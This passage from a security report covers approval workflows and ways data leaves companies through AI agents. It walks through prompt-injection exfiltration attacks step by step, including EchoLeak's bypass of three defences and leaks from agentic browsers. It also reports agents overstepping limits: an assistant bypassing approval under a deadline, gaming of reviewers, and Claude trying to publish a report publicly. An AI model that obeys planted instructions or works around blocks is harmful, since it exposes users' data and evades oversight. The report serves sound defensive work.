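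Approving a plan is safer if software enforces it, as in Shavit's plan check. If the sales agent's approved plan lists one customer's contract and tickets, the gateway can let those requests through and ask for approval again only if the agent requests the whole table. As with narrow permissions, this is harder for open-ended tasks. A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval prompts without broadening the agent's permissions. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

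Two-person approval takes longer but makes it harder for one careless person to cause damage. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the volunteers who saw the fullest screen approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of harmless ones. If two such people both had to approve a request and made their mistakes independently, about 6% of unsafe requests and 74% of harmless ones would go through. The actual protection would probably be weaker, because a request that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

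If both people receive the request at the same time and their response times vary at random, as in the earlier queueing model, the average wait for both to respond is 1.5 times the average wait for one. That delay could be acceptable before an agent deletes a production database, but excessive for a query that returns 20 prices.

### When nobody answers

If 4.35% of requests timed out, as in the Duo logins, about 18 of the 408 daily alerts in the earlier example would go unanswered. A company needs to decide in advance what happens to them.

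The safest default is to refuse a request that nobody answers. Otherwise, an agent could get access without review by asking at night. The workflow can first send the request to a backup approver, who must also have authority over the data. If nobody responds, the sales agent can finish the summary without the comparison and tell the account manager what is missing.

The agent should know whether somebody refused its request or nobody answered. According to OpenAI's documentation, when Codex's automated reviewer times out, Codex returns a message that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The agent can reasonably ask again later after a timeout, but it shouldn't do so after a refusal.

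Refusing a request is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. For example, a security agent might need to disconnect an infected server while its usual approver is asleep. A company can prepare emergency access for such cases, limited to a few named actions and set to expire within an hour or so. Using this access should alert several people at once and lead to a review the next day.

A person should activate the emergency access. Vuppala's assistant tried to bypass approval because of an ordinary deadline, so an agent that could declare its own emergencies might do so too often. If nobody can be on call, a fixed rule could let the agent take one easily reversible step, such as disconnecting the server, but not erasing it.

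### What happens after a denial

An agent can often finish its task after a refusal if it knows the reason. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says this makes mistaken blocks tolerable, since the agent usually needs only one retry after each.

Codex gives its agent similar instructions after Auto-review refuses an action. The agent must not pursue the same result indirectly, and has to find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. The agent might not follow these instructions, so Trębacz and colleagues also monitor for attempts to game the reviewer.

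Both products limit how many times an agent can keep trying after being refused. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and no user is there to take over, Claude Code ends the run. A company should therefore design unattended tasks that can stop halfway without causing damage. As of May 2026, Codex interrupted its agent's current turn after three consecutive refusals or ten in the last 50 reviews.

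Mistaken blocks alone should rarely trigger the larger limits. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured, an agent would perform about 5,000 harmless actions before 20 were mistakenly blocked. The two products differ more for an agent that misbehaves occasionally. If a reviewer refused every sixth action, Codex would let the agent continue because it would never reach ten refusals in 50 reviews, while Claude Code would stop it at the 20th refusal, after 120 reviewed actions.

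In Codex, a user can override a refusal by selecting one recently refused action and approving it for one retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions. Auto-review also examines the retry, and can refuse it again if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This second review is a sensible precaution, because people in Anthropic's study approved many commands that auto mode had blocked.

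Human approvers should also give reasons when they refuse a request, because a bare "no" leaves the agent to guess what would be allowed. A reply such as "Use 20 similar customers and leave out the contacts" lets the sales agent continue. The workflow should also record the refusal. Otherwise, the agent could send the same request to the backup approver, who might approve it.

### Recording decisions and testing approvers

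The log should record what the approver saw, what they decided, how long they took, what the gateway then ran and what the result was. In Vuppala's example, the assistant checks whether Emily can open the dashboard, because a missing licence could still block her after the approval.

These records help a company check whether approvers actually review requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. It recommends tracking approval times and the share of requests that approvers edit or reject, and checking the quality of a sample of decisions.

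Approval times are easy to misread. A two-second approval of a familiar request may be fine, but nobody could read the sales agent's full approval screen in two seconds. A company can test approvers more directly by inserting a request with a serious error, blocking it from taking effect, and seeing whether the approver notices. Anthropic did this with paid testers. A company that repeats the test every few months with its own staff would learn how many harmful requests its approvers catch.

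## How data leaves a company through an agent's browsing

Once an approver allows the sales agent's query, customer data is in the agent's session. The agent's next request, to open an outside website, can carry that data out of the company. An attacker may have arranged this, or the agent may have made a mistake.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data by prompt injection: the agent can read private data, it reads content an attacker could have written, and it can send data somewhere the attacker can collect it.

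The sales agent meets all three. It reads the customer table, reads support tickets that customers write, and opens websites. Someone could file a ticket containing an instruction to look up prices and open a particular web address. They would not need a password, because the agent would read and send the data with the account manager's permissions.

Removing any one condition breaks this path, but the costs differ.

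| Condition removed | Change to the sales agent | Effect on a planted instruction | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It reads only public information | It finds nothing worth stealing | The renewal summary itself |
| Untrusted content | It reads only records that staff wrote | It never reaches the agent | Tickets, customers' emails and websites |
| A way out | It can't open websites or send messages, and its answer appears as plain text | It can spoil the summary but can't deliver prices to the attacker | News about the customer |

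Partial removal helps too. If the agent's token covers only one customer, a planted instruction can steal only that customer's records.

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of notes on such attacks, argues that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove without making the agent much less useful. That seems right for the sales agent, which needs customer records and tickets for every summary but needs an outside website for only a few.

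The three conditions can also come from separate products. A company might connect one vendor's database tool to another vendor's browsing tool. Neither tool meets all three conditions by itself, but an agent that uses both does, and neither vendor can fix that.

### Why opening a page can send data

To request a page, a browser has to send the website the part of the web address that follows the site's name, and that part can contain almost any text.

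```
https://news.example/search?customer=1042&price=18500
```

Websites normally use this part of the address for things like search terms and page numbers. Here it gives the operator of news.example a customer number and a price, which the server will probably keep in its routine request log. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server receives the full address before it returns a "not found" error.

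A web address can hold only a limited amount of data. If each address can hold 2,000 characters and each row of the customer table takes 100, sending all 12,000 rows would require about 600 page loads. A company might notice that many, but it is much less likely to notice a single page load that carries a password or the prices its ten largest customers pay. Encryption doesn't protect the data, because it hides most of the address from the company's network monitor but not from the website that receives it.

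An agent can leak data through the links it chooses to follow, even if it never composes a web address itself. In July 2026 Willison described a flaw that Ayush Paul had found in Anthropic's Claude chat app. The app's page-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already read. Paul built a site where the agent's choice of links spelled out information about the user, and he recovered a name, a home city and an employer. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem, and has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it reads.

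### Images, forms, uploads and messages

Web addresses are one of several routes that a company has to consider.

| Route | How the data leaves | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The agent opens an address that contains the data | The website's operator |
| Automatically loaded image | The agent writes an image address that contains the data, and another program fetches the image | The operator of the image's server |
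| Form | The agent types the data into a page, which then submits it | The website's operator, or the public if the form posts a comment |
| Upload | The agent copies a file to an outside service | Whoever controls the account |
| Message | The agent sends an email or chat message | The recipient |
| Public code site | The agent publishes a file or proposes a change to public code | Anybody |

Leaks through images are easy to overlook because the agent doesn't make the web request itself. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, the mail program fetched the images, and data in the image addresses could reach an attacker.

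A website's name doesn't show who will receive an uploaded file. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own file storage service. The security company PromptArmor showed that the agent could upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented case of theft through an image is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and files to answer questions. The security company Aim Security found the flaw, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report.

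1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains planted instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot writes an answer that includes an image address with confidential information in it.
4. The chat window tries to display the image, and the resulting request delivers the information to the attacker.

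Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. It still works only if the employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email.

Microsoft had three relevant defences, and Aim's researchers got past all of them. One filter looked for planted instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and a third defence let the chat window load images only from approved sites. The approved sites included a Microsoft service that could fetch pages from elsewhere, so the image request reached the attacker through that service.

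Aim reported the flaw privately in early 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it in June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that anybody lost data. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

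The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A planted email led the tool to search a Gmail inbox and put what it found in a web address. The request to that address came from the service's own servers, so it might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or laptop. A company that monitors only its own network and computers could miss such a leak.

### A calendar invitation in Perplexity's browser

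An agent in a web browser can often open whatever its user can. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* shows the consequences in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Zenity sells security software for AI agents.

Zenity's researchers sent a calendar invitation that contained planted instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the instructions led the agent to an outside website and then to files on the user's own computer. The agent found a file of dummy passwords, read it and opened a web page whose address contained the file's contents. Comet treated this last step as an ordinary page load. In one run, which took place in the background, it gave no warning. In another, it warned the user only after the data had left, which was too late to stop the leak but would still let a user know to change the passwords.

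Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. Zenity confirmed a fix on 13 February 2026 and announced its findings on 3 March (Zenity (2026)). The fix blocks Comet's agent from opening files on the user's computer, but the agent can still read invitations and open websites. Data in the user's webmail or an online customer database would need other protection.

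In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that Zenity had hijacked the agents in Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, as well as the one in Comet. Zenity had told Anthropic and OpenAI about the problems months earlier, but neither had fixed them when the article was published.

### When an agent carries data between websites

A web browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading another website's pages, so a news site in one tab can't read the customer database in the next. An agent can read both tabs, and what it reads in the database stays in its session when it switches to the news site. It can then type customer data into the news site's comment box without any script violating the policy.

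In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with AI agents or assistants early in 2026. They built a web page that displayed a second website inside a frame. When the user asked ChatGPT Atlas to summarise the page, a planted instruction led the agent to put the framed website's content into a form, which submitted itself. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same kind of theft if a planted instruction succeeded. The attack works only on websites that allow other sites to display them in a frame.

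Brave, Edge and Firefox restricted their agents more and had stronger protection. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry data from one website to another. In each run, an agent first handled private information on a mock website, such as a bank or an HR portal, and then did a harmless task on a second site that contained planted instructions. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted information into the second site.

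Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs. The sample is small, with three runs for each pair of websites, because the researchers had to operate Atlas by hand. They ran the open-source browser BrowserOS 100 times per pair. When BrowserOS used GPT-5.4 and the attacks were handwritten, it leaked data in 3% to 42% of runs if the second site resembled Reddit, and in 81% to 100% if it resembled Google Forms. One likely reason is that forms are meant to collect information, so an extra question looks normal. The attacker also controlled the whole form but only part of the discussion page.

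### Why test results disagree

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Saban, of the AI evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers. None of 140 attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on multi-step tasks. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 2.6%.

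GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in Saban's study but often leaked data in the study by Wang and colleagues. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this. Saban thinks his handwritten instructions resembled ones that current models have learned to reject. Wang and colleagues tailored their instructions to each page and asked for information the agent had just handled. Saban's attacks also had aims other than stealing data, such as making the agent stop work.

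The models did much worse when Saban tested them as coding agents. He planted instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job. The planted instructions succeeded 33% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 67% against GPT-5.4, averaged across attack methods. A company can't assume that a model that browses safely will also be safe when it writes code.

A small model can be far more vulnerable. In *Silent Egress* (2026), web pages with planted instructions made an open model with about seven billion parameters contact the attacker's server in roughly 88% of runs. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. The paper's conclusion that outgoing requests are a very clear sign of an attack is too strong, because the harmless pages gave the model no reason to contact that server, whereas a sales agent regularly has good reasons to visit new websites.

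These results also don't show how often an agent will encounter planted instructions at work. Earlier tests of agents' behaviour largely relied on attacks written for the test, according to *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark built mainly from attacks that appeared in real use. Planted instructions evidently exist outside laboratories, though Uber rarely saw them among its own agents.

### The Trajectory Labs test

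Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each one ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as sending out sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details.

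The counts below follow from Anthropic's percentages and 720 attempts per model. The three Claude models were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Agent | Setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Auto mode | 0 of 2,160 | 0% |
| Three Claude models | No permission checks | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

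The second row matters most for judging auto mode. Without auto mode, the Claude models resisted almost every attack, leaving only about two successful attacks for it to prevent. The test is therefore good evidence about the models but very little evidence about Anthropic's automated reviewer. Many more attacks succeeded without OpenAI's Auto-review, which cut the number by about 70%.

A 5.83% success rate is still a serious problem if an attacker can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 70%. Zero successes don't prove safety either. Running one scenario ten times doesn't test ten different attacks, and no successes in 72 scenarios would be compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of similar ones.

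The comparison between the two companies is also limited because the testers optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than any model in the table. It's unclear which company this favoured. The attacks might work better on other Claude models than on the other company's models, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to avoid the older model's weaknesses.

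All the agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them.

Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package the agent installs during its normal work.

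### Leaks without an attacker

Data can also leave without any planted instruction. In the case inside Anthropic mentioned earlier, an internal upload failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

Anthropic presents uploading the report to a public code-sharing site as Claude's own fallback and mentions no attacker. Claude seems to have treated the site as a substitute for the internal drive, since either would have made the report available. Developers use such sites every day, so the upload would not look strange in itself, but anybody could have read the report there.

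A mistake like this requires only access to private data and a way to send it outside the company. Limiting Claude to trusted internal documents would have protected the company from prompt injection, but it would not have kept the report from being published. Restricting how data can leave protects against both, which is another reason to start with that restriction.

Wang and colleagues also produced leaks without an attacker. They placed a website with private information in a frame on another site, then asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. The agent put private information in the text box in every run, with all three models they tried. It arguably did what the user asked, but the user may not have realised that the frame belonged to a different website. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, without planted instructions,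 it leaked nothing.

The response to a leak depends on its cause. If an attacker caused the leak, the company should assume that somebody has the data within seconds and will use it. If the leak was a mistake, perhaps nobody has looked at the file yet, so deleting it quickly may prevent harm. In either case, the company should replace any password in the file, because automated programs search public code for passwords.

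Employees and agents can also send data out by mistake without visiting a website, because when an outside company runs the model, it receives everything in their prompts. Uber found 26 kinds of credentials outside its network, and Li and colleagues say that there were soon more alerts about them than people could review by hand.

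## Controls that keep sensitive data from leaving

The most reliable way to prevent a leak is to keep sensitive data from reaching the model. A phone number that never enters the sales agent's session can't leave through a web address, a form or the model provider's servers. Later controls have to recognise the data on its way out, and each covers only some of the routes.

### Limiting fields and redacting text

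The renewal summary needs one customer's contract and tickets. If the account manager also wants a price comparison, the agent needs other customers' prices but not their contacts. A database administrator can give the agent a view, which is a version of the table with only selected rows and columns. The view leaves out the contacts column, so no software has to recognise phone numbers. However, somebody has to change the view when a task does need contacts.

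Support tickets are harder to protect because customers write names, phone numbers and sometimes passwords into ordinary sentences. Redaction software searches the text for these details and replaces each one with a placeholder, such as "CONTACT_1". A program outside the model can keep the list of real names and restore them in the finished summary. It should do this only for approved destinations, such as the account manager's screen. If it restored names in every outgoing message, the agent could send a placeholder to an outside website and the program would fill in the real name.

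Redaction also makes mistakes. If the software recognises 99% of names and the tickets contain 200, there is an 87% chance that it misses at least one. It can also remove every name from a ticket but leave a description that fits only one company, such as "the airport that had the outage in March". And the agent can't do work that depends on the removed details, such as noticing that a contact's email address belongs to a company the customer has since sold.

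### Uber's filter for secrets in prompts

Passwords and keys are easier to find than names because many have a fixed format. At Uber, Li and colleagues added a filter that checks prompts for credentials before the prompts leave an employee's laptop. It uses hooks, a feature that the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code gained in late 2025. A hook runs a company's own program at a set point in the agent's work, and the program can read, change or block the data passing through.

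Uber's program looks for known patterns and for strings of characters that seem random. A pattern might be a fixed prefix followed by a certain number of letters and digits. A common measure of randomness is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The 16 characters of "customer-records" have an entropy of 3.2 bits per character, because several letters repeat. A string of 16 different characters has 4 bits per character, so a threshold of 3.6 would separate the two. But no string of eight or fewer characters can exceed 3 bits per character, so this threshold would miss every password that short. It would also flag some harmless strings, such as long record numbers.

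Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the filter correctly identified 206 credentials and flagged six other strings by mistake, a precision of 97.2%. The 95% confidence interval, based on 212 detections, is roughly 94% to 99%. Six mistakes in that many sessions interrupt very little work, so a company has little reason not to use such a filter.

The filter's 97.2% precision doesn't measure how many credentials got past it, because precision counts only the strings that the filter flagged. Precision would be the same whether employees' prompts contained 210 real credentials, of which the filter caught 98%, or 2,060, of which it caught 10%. To estimate the share that the filter catches (its recall), a company could put dummy credentials of every kind it uses into test prompts and count how many the filter blocks.

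A filter that caught every credential would still leave most business data unprotected. The sentence "our largest client pays a little under nineteen thousand" reveals a price but contains no unusual pattern or random string. Li and colleagues found that simple checks work well for fixed patterns but fail when the decision depends on context or company policy. An agent can also read a password from a file after the user sends a harmless prompt, so a company that copies the filter should check whether it also covers tool results.

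### Website lists and checks on links

Once data is in the session, the next controls limit which sites the agent can visit. A website allowlist blocks requests to sites that aren't on it, but it doesn't stop leaks through approved sites, such as the uploads to an attacker's account described earlier.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two other reasons why lists of approved sites are not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on an approved site and end on an attacker's. A strict list also causes frequent warnings, which people can learn to click through.

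OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses. A crawler like a search engine's builds the index without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. If not, the software prompts the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The same check covers images that load automatically.

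For the sales agent, the customer's news page would probably be in the index, but an address containing the customer's number and price would not. The check therefore stops the leak without having to recognise a price. Some harmless links also fail, because an article published ten minutes ago may not be in the index yet and a search page for an unusual phrase may never be added. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT also asks for confirmation of every link to websites that have opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI.

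Users may want to approve some of these links. For example, a link to a car search can include the fact that the user lives in London, which the search needs to be useful. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes how the company's protection, Safe Url, handles such cases. When Safe Url detects that an address would pass on information from the conversation, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. Safe Url also covers pages the agent visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

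OpenAI's post on link checking gives no rate of missed leaks or mistaken warnings, and it claims protection only against leaks through the link's address. The agent could still leak prices by typing them into a form on a public page. An index of public addresses also wouldn't by itself prevent the leak that Paul found in Claude's app, where the agent's choice of links revealed the information.

### Chrome's limits on moving data between sites

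Google's design for Chrome covers typing and clicking as well as links. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of websites for each task, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent can read sites on both lists, but it can click and type only on sites on the read-writable list. When the agent proposes a new site, a separate check that never receives web content determines whether the task needs it. Chrome doesn't show the model any frames from sites on neither list.

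For an agent writing a renewal summary, the customer's news site would be read-only, while the company's document editor would be both readable and writable. If the news site contained a planted instruction to post prices in its comment box, Chrome would block the agent from typing there. The agent could still copy prices into the document editor, because the lists let data from any readable site reach any writable one. They therefore give much less protection when a task needs many writable sites, such as comparing quotes from ten suppliers through their contact forms.

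A read-only site can still receive data through a page's address. Chrome therefore has a fixed rule, similar to OpenAI's check, that restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

Chrome also has a reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only details about the action, such as the site and the kind of step. Like Claude Code's auto mode, it doesn't read the content that might contain planted instructions. If it rejects several actions, the agent can hand the task back to the user. Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly.

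The first version kept only the read-writable list from this design. Parker explains that it is hard to balance security and convenience before seeing how people use the agent. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined Chrome with Gemini in early 2026, they still found conditions that would allow data theft between sites if a planted instruction succeeded. The design may therefore protect users better than the product did at that time. Google attacks the agent with automatically generated websites and uses the attacks' success rate to guide its engineering, but Parker doesn't report the rate.

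### Separating logged-in and logged-out work

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents the Atlas agent's access to the same context and data as its user as useful. But if the user is logged in to their email, an instruction on a news page can send the agent to their email account.

A browser stays logged in to a site by storing a small file called a cookie. A separate browser session has its own cookies, so an agent that opens the customer database there gets only the login page. This stops the agent from collecting private data through the browser, but it doesn't protect data already in the model's input, such as prices.

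The company therefore has to separate the models' inputs as well. One agent could research the customer's public news without access to any company data and return a page of notes. A second agent could combine the notes with the contract but would be unable to open websites or send messages. A planted instruction in the news could still put a false statement in the summary, but neither agent would have both the contract's prices and a way to send them out.

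The arrangement makes research worse. The first agent doesn't have the contract's contents, so it can't look for news about a specific product the customer buys. It can't read subscription articles unless the company gives it an account. It also has to search for the customer's name, which reveals something about the company's interests to the search provider. For a renewal summary, these losses seem small.

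### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a stricter setting in February for organisations that handle very sensitive data. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Even if a planted instruction makes ChatGPT put sensitive data in a web address, the attacker's server never receives that address.

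According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables agent mode and Deep Research, which is a major drawback for anyone who wants an agent. It also prevents ChatGPT from downloading files, and web search may return old results or none. The account manager could still upload a contract and ask for a summary, but she would have to look for the latest news herself. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

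Lockdown Mode also leaves some routes open. It doesn't affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, so data could leave by email if an administrator allows an email app to send messages. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk, and OpenAI recommends against actions such as posting to a place with a broad or uncertain audience.

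The setting defends against data theft, but a planted instruction in an uploaded file or a stored page can still make an answer wrong, so the user has to check it.

### Data loss prevention at the moment of sending

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content that is about to leave. Companies have long used it to check employees' emails and uploads. It looks for patterns such as card numbers, for words on a list, or for exact copies of data the company has registered. To protect the customer table, a company could register every customer's email address and block any outgoing text that contains more than 20 of them.

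That rule would stop the sales agent from uploading the whole table but let it email one customer. A limit of one address would catch smaller leaks, but it would also block an ordinary message to three people at the same client. Prices are harder to protect. The number 18,500 could be a price, a page count or a population, so blocking it would cause constant false alarms. DLP can also miss data that the agent has translated, summarised or reformatted, all of which language models do easily.

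Where the software runs also affects what it can inspect. Software in the browser can read a form before encryption hides its contents from the company's network. It can't inspect a request that comes from the model provider's own servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack.

Google sells data loss prevention for AI agents in Chrome Enterprise Premium, its browser for companies. Berschadski (2026), who manages the product, says in *Future Mode Part 2* that it applies a company's rules to agents as it does to employees and can block transfers of personal or financial data to public language models. Chrome's history also marks the background pages that an agent opened, which would help an investigator separate the agent's actions from the account manager's. Berschadski gives no detection rates.

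He also says an agent can't export data if its user isn't allowed to. This wouldn't stop the sales agent if the account manager is allowed to export the table for her own work.

### When the same code push is routine or a leak

For some transfers, the destination says more than the content. Developers share code by pushing it to a repository, a store that keeps every version of a project. A coding agent might run this command:

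```
git push origin renewal-report
```

"Origin" is a nickname for an address in the project's settings, so the same command can send the same code to very different places.

| Where "origin" points | Who can read the code | What the push means |
|---|---|---|
| The team's private repository | The team | Routine work |
| A public repository | Anybody | A leak, unless the company meant to publish the code |
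| An employee's personal private repository | The employee, even after leaving the company | The company loses control of the code |

Before a code push runs, Claude Code's auto mode now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It does the same for proposed code changes. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule that reads only the code cannot tell these destinations apart. Anthropic has also given the reviewing model rules that distinguish secrets from other confidential information and specify where each may go.

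That second distinction also matters inside the company. In one incident in Anthropic's records, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for a code-hosting site to an internal computing cluster. Nothing left the company, but the token may have become available to colleagues who should not have had it. A check that only tests whether a destination is internal would have allowed the upload.

Sending code or secrets outside the company is one of auto mode's hard denials, so the reviewing model can't treat a vague request as permission to publish. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This makes legitimate publishing less convenient, since a developer who releases open-source code every week may have to do that step by hand unless the company's settings cover it.

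A hard denial works only if the reviewing model recognises the transfer, and in Anthropic's March test the model missed 5.7% of the artificial exfiltration attempts. The attempts included pushes to untrusted repositories, web requests carrying sensitive data, and credentials in web addresses, and many were disguised. Anthropic described the destination check in August and hasn't published a separate result for it. The check also applies only during the push, so it can't help if somebody later makes a private repository public.

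### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control combines the checks on content and destination. Software labels each piece of data when it enters the system, and anything made from that data inherits the label. Before data leaves, the software applies a fixed rule to decide whether data with that label may go to that destination. Because the software has recorded which data went into a rewritten sentence, it doesn't have to recognise a price in it.

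For the sales agent, the label can be the set of customers whose confidential data contributed to a text. When the agent combines two texts, the software combines the sets:

label(A and B together) = label(A) ∪ label(B)

Each destination has its own set, which contains the customers whose data it may receive. The software allows a transfer only if

label(data) ⊆ allowed(destination)

Every customer in the data's label must also be in the destination's set. Customer 1042's contract ends next month, and the agent has compared that customer's price with those of 20 others.

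| Text | Label | Outside news site (nobody's data) | Email to customer 1042 (its own data) | Account manager's screen (all customers' data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from public news | Empty | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summary of the contract and tickets | 1042 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summary with the price comparison | 1042 and 20 others | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The email in the last row is a good test because the recipient is familiar and DLP might find no registered data in the message, but the label still shows that 20 other customers' prices went into it.

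The rule may be too strict here. A summary showing only that the customer pays 5% more than average may be harmless to send, but it has the same label as a list of all 20 prices. Over a long task, labels grow and the software blocks more and more. The usual remedy is a trusted step that is allowed to reduce a label under fixed conditions. For example, ordinary code could calculate an average over at least 20 customers and remove their numbers from its label. Somebody has to decide whether this is safe, since a customer who knows a few of the prices might work out another.

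Once a language model has read the whole customer table, nobody can tell which rows influenced what it writes next, so the software has to include all 12,000 customers in the label of everything the model writes afterwards. Under the rule above, the agent could then no longer send even a web search to an outside site. It could read the news before the table, but few tasks allow that order.

Two research systems keep data away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, one model turns the user's request into a short program without reading any outside content. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and pages. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the rules before making it. FIDES, from Microsoft, labels tool results and can store them as variables, so the planning model can refer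 to "the customer table" without reading it.

Both systems also track whether data is trustworthy. The software can allow an outgoing email if the recipient's address comes from the customer database and refuse it if the address comes from a support ticket. Because no model applies this rule, a planted instruction can't override it. The guarantee depends on correct labels, correct rules and a check on every route by which data can leave, and it doesn't stop false information in a ticket from making the summary wrong.

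The approach suits tasks that a model can plan in advance. It works much less well for a task like "do whatever the customer asks in this ticket", because the plan then has to depend on untrusted text. The approach may still have only a small effect on ordinary work in some settings, as did the monitor Hossain and colleagues built, which passes on restrictions in a similar way.

Parker names CaMeL as a partial inspiration for Chrome's User Alignment Critic. But the critic is a model, so it can misjudge an action, and its approval doesn't provide the same kind of guarantee as a fixed rule.

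Four ways of leaking the customer data show how much the controls differ. The table assumes that each control works as designed.

| Transfer | Link check | News site is read-only | DLP with registered customer addresses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price in a web address on the news site | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Stop it |
| 500 contacts typed into the news site's comment box | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stop it |
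| The whole table uploaded to an outsider's account on an approved storage service | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it if it inspects uploads there | Stop it if the rule covers individual accounts |
| One customer's price emailed to another customer | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stop it |

Labels cover the most cases but require changes to every tool the agent uses, which a company that buys its agent from a vendor may be unable to make. The other three controls are easier to add and stop some of the largest leaks. For the last row, a company without labels could have the account manager check each email before the agent sends it.

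### Blocking AI browsers or allowing them under controls

A company can avoid much of this work by banning browsers with built-in AI agents. The advisory firm Gartner recommended this in its December 2025 report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes Gartner's advice to security chiefs to block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future".

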